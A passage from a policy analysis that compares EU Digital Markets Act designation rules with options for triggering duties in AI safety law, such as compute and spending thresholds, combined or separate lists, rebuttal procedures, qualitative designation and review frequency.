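The Open Markets Institute makes the opposite criticism of the Commission. It welcomes the law's early effects but thinks the 2026 review missed the chance to deal with cloud computing and AI. It wants the Commission to designate dominant AI assistants immediately and investigate whether foundation models need their own category. It also points to reports that fear of retaliation from the Trump administration was delaying enforcement decisions.

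The DMA has given some competitors a better chance, but it isn't yet clear that it can make a concentrated market much less concentrated. This is weak evidence either way about whether similar duties would spread control over AI more widely, because two years is a short time to undo positions that companies built over one or two decades, and AI markets are younger.

### Both triggers, either trigger or separate lists

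A law that combines capability and reach could require both triggers, accept either one, or give each its own list of duties.

Requiring both a capable model and a large user base is the worst option for most safety duties. In the earlier comparison of eight developers, this rule exempted Anthropic from testing for dangerous capabilities because too few people in the EU were known to use its products. It also gives a developer a reason to sell through partners, whose users may not appear in its own count. It could still suit a narrow duty that makes sense only for a capable model in mass use, such as continuous monitoring for attacks that take over people's AI agents.

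Imposing duties on any company that meets either trigger avoids most of those gaps, but gives companies such as Tarnbeck and the companion app Chatterby duties that don't fit them. The poor fit matters less when the duties are light. Both companies could reasonably be required to register with a regulator and report serious incidents, and neither would need a large legal department to comply.

Keeping a separate list of companies for each type of risk is the best way to match duties to risks. The EU already has something similar in the AI Act, the DSA and the DMA. The drawback is that one product can fall under several laws, with disputes about where each begins. For example, ChatGPT's designation as a search engine left the status of its ordinary conversations unclear.

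Legislators could reduce those disputes on the capability list by applying its duties to the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a law that would cover any developer with at least one model trained on 10^26 operations, or at a computing cost of $100 million, and regulate all of that developer's risky activities. A developer that had trained one very large model would have to assess its capable smaller models too. They see this as a useful step towards a pure company-level trigger.

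A compute threshold alone would still miss a company whose models all fell below it. Letting companies also qualify for the capability list through research spending would cover more of those companies, though not Pinnock.

### Rebuttal, qualitative designation and review

The AI Act already lets companies contest a classification based on a threshold. Under the DMA, such challenges succeeded for about a third of the services that met the thresholds, which suggests that a numerical threshold needs some way to correct false positives. But a mistaken exemption can do more harm in safety law. Businesses that lose protection because the Commission wrongly decides a browser isn't a gateway can regain it when the decision is reversed, whereas a dangerous model that is wrongly exempted may be stolen, and no later decision can get it back. A demanding standard of proof, with the duties in force until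 the regulator decides, is therefore easier to defend for AI than for browsers.

Letting developers rebut the presumption that they are covered also affects whether they look for dangerous capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a dangerous capability itself triggered the duties, developers would have a reason not to investigate it. When compute or spending triggers them, the developer is already covered and has a reason to run safety tests, because the results could support an exemption. The developer can still choose which results to submit, so the regulator needs access to the model or reports from independent testers. An exemption should also lapse when the developer substantially changes the model.

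Qualitative designation is probably the most useful procedure to borrow, because any numerical threshold will miss some companies. It is the only one of these tools that could cover Pinnock. The AI Act already has a version based on the model rather than the cost of switching provider. A safety regulator could also consider how well the company protects the model.

The DMA's investigations are too slow for this purpose. The Commission's cloud investigations had lasted more than a year without a confirmed designation, and a developer could train and release several models in that time. A safety law could impose temporary duties when an investigation opens, perhaps limited to security and incident reports, and end them if the regulator didn't reach a decision within a few months. Published criteria and a right to go to court would make it harder for officials to use this power against companies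 they disliked.

Regular review is easier to adopt, but the DMA's three-year cycle is too long for AI. The Stanford CRFM group wanted the AI Office to be able to change thresholds rapidly. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a company-level trigger to need fewer changes, and think legislators without technical training could follow changes in companies more easily than changes in models. Frequent changes also make planning harder for developers, who set budgets and schedule large training runs in advance. A yearly review, with several months' notice before a new threshold applied, would give them time to adjust.
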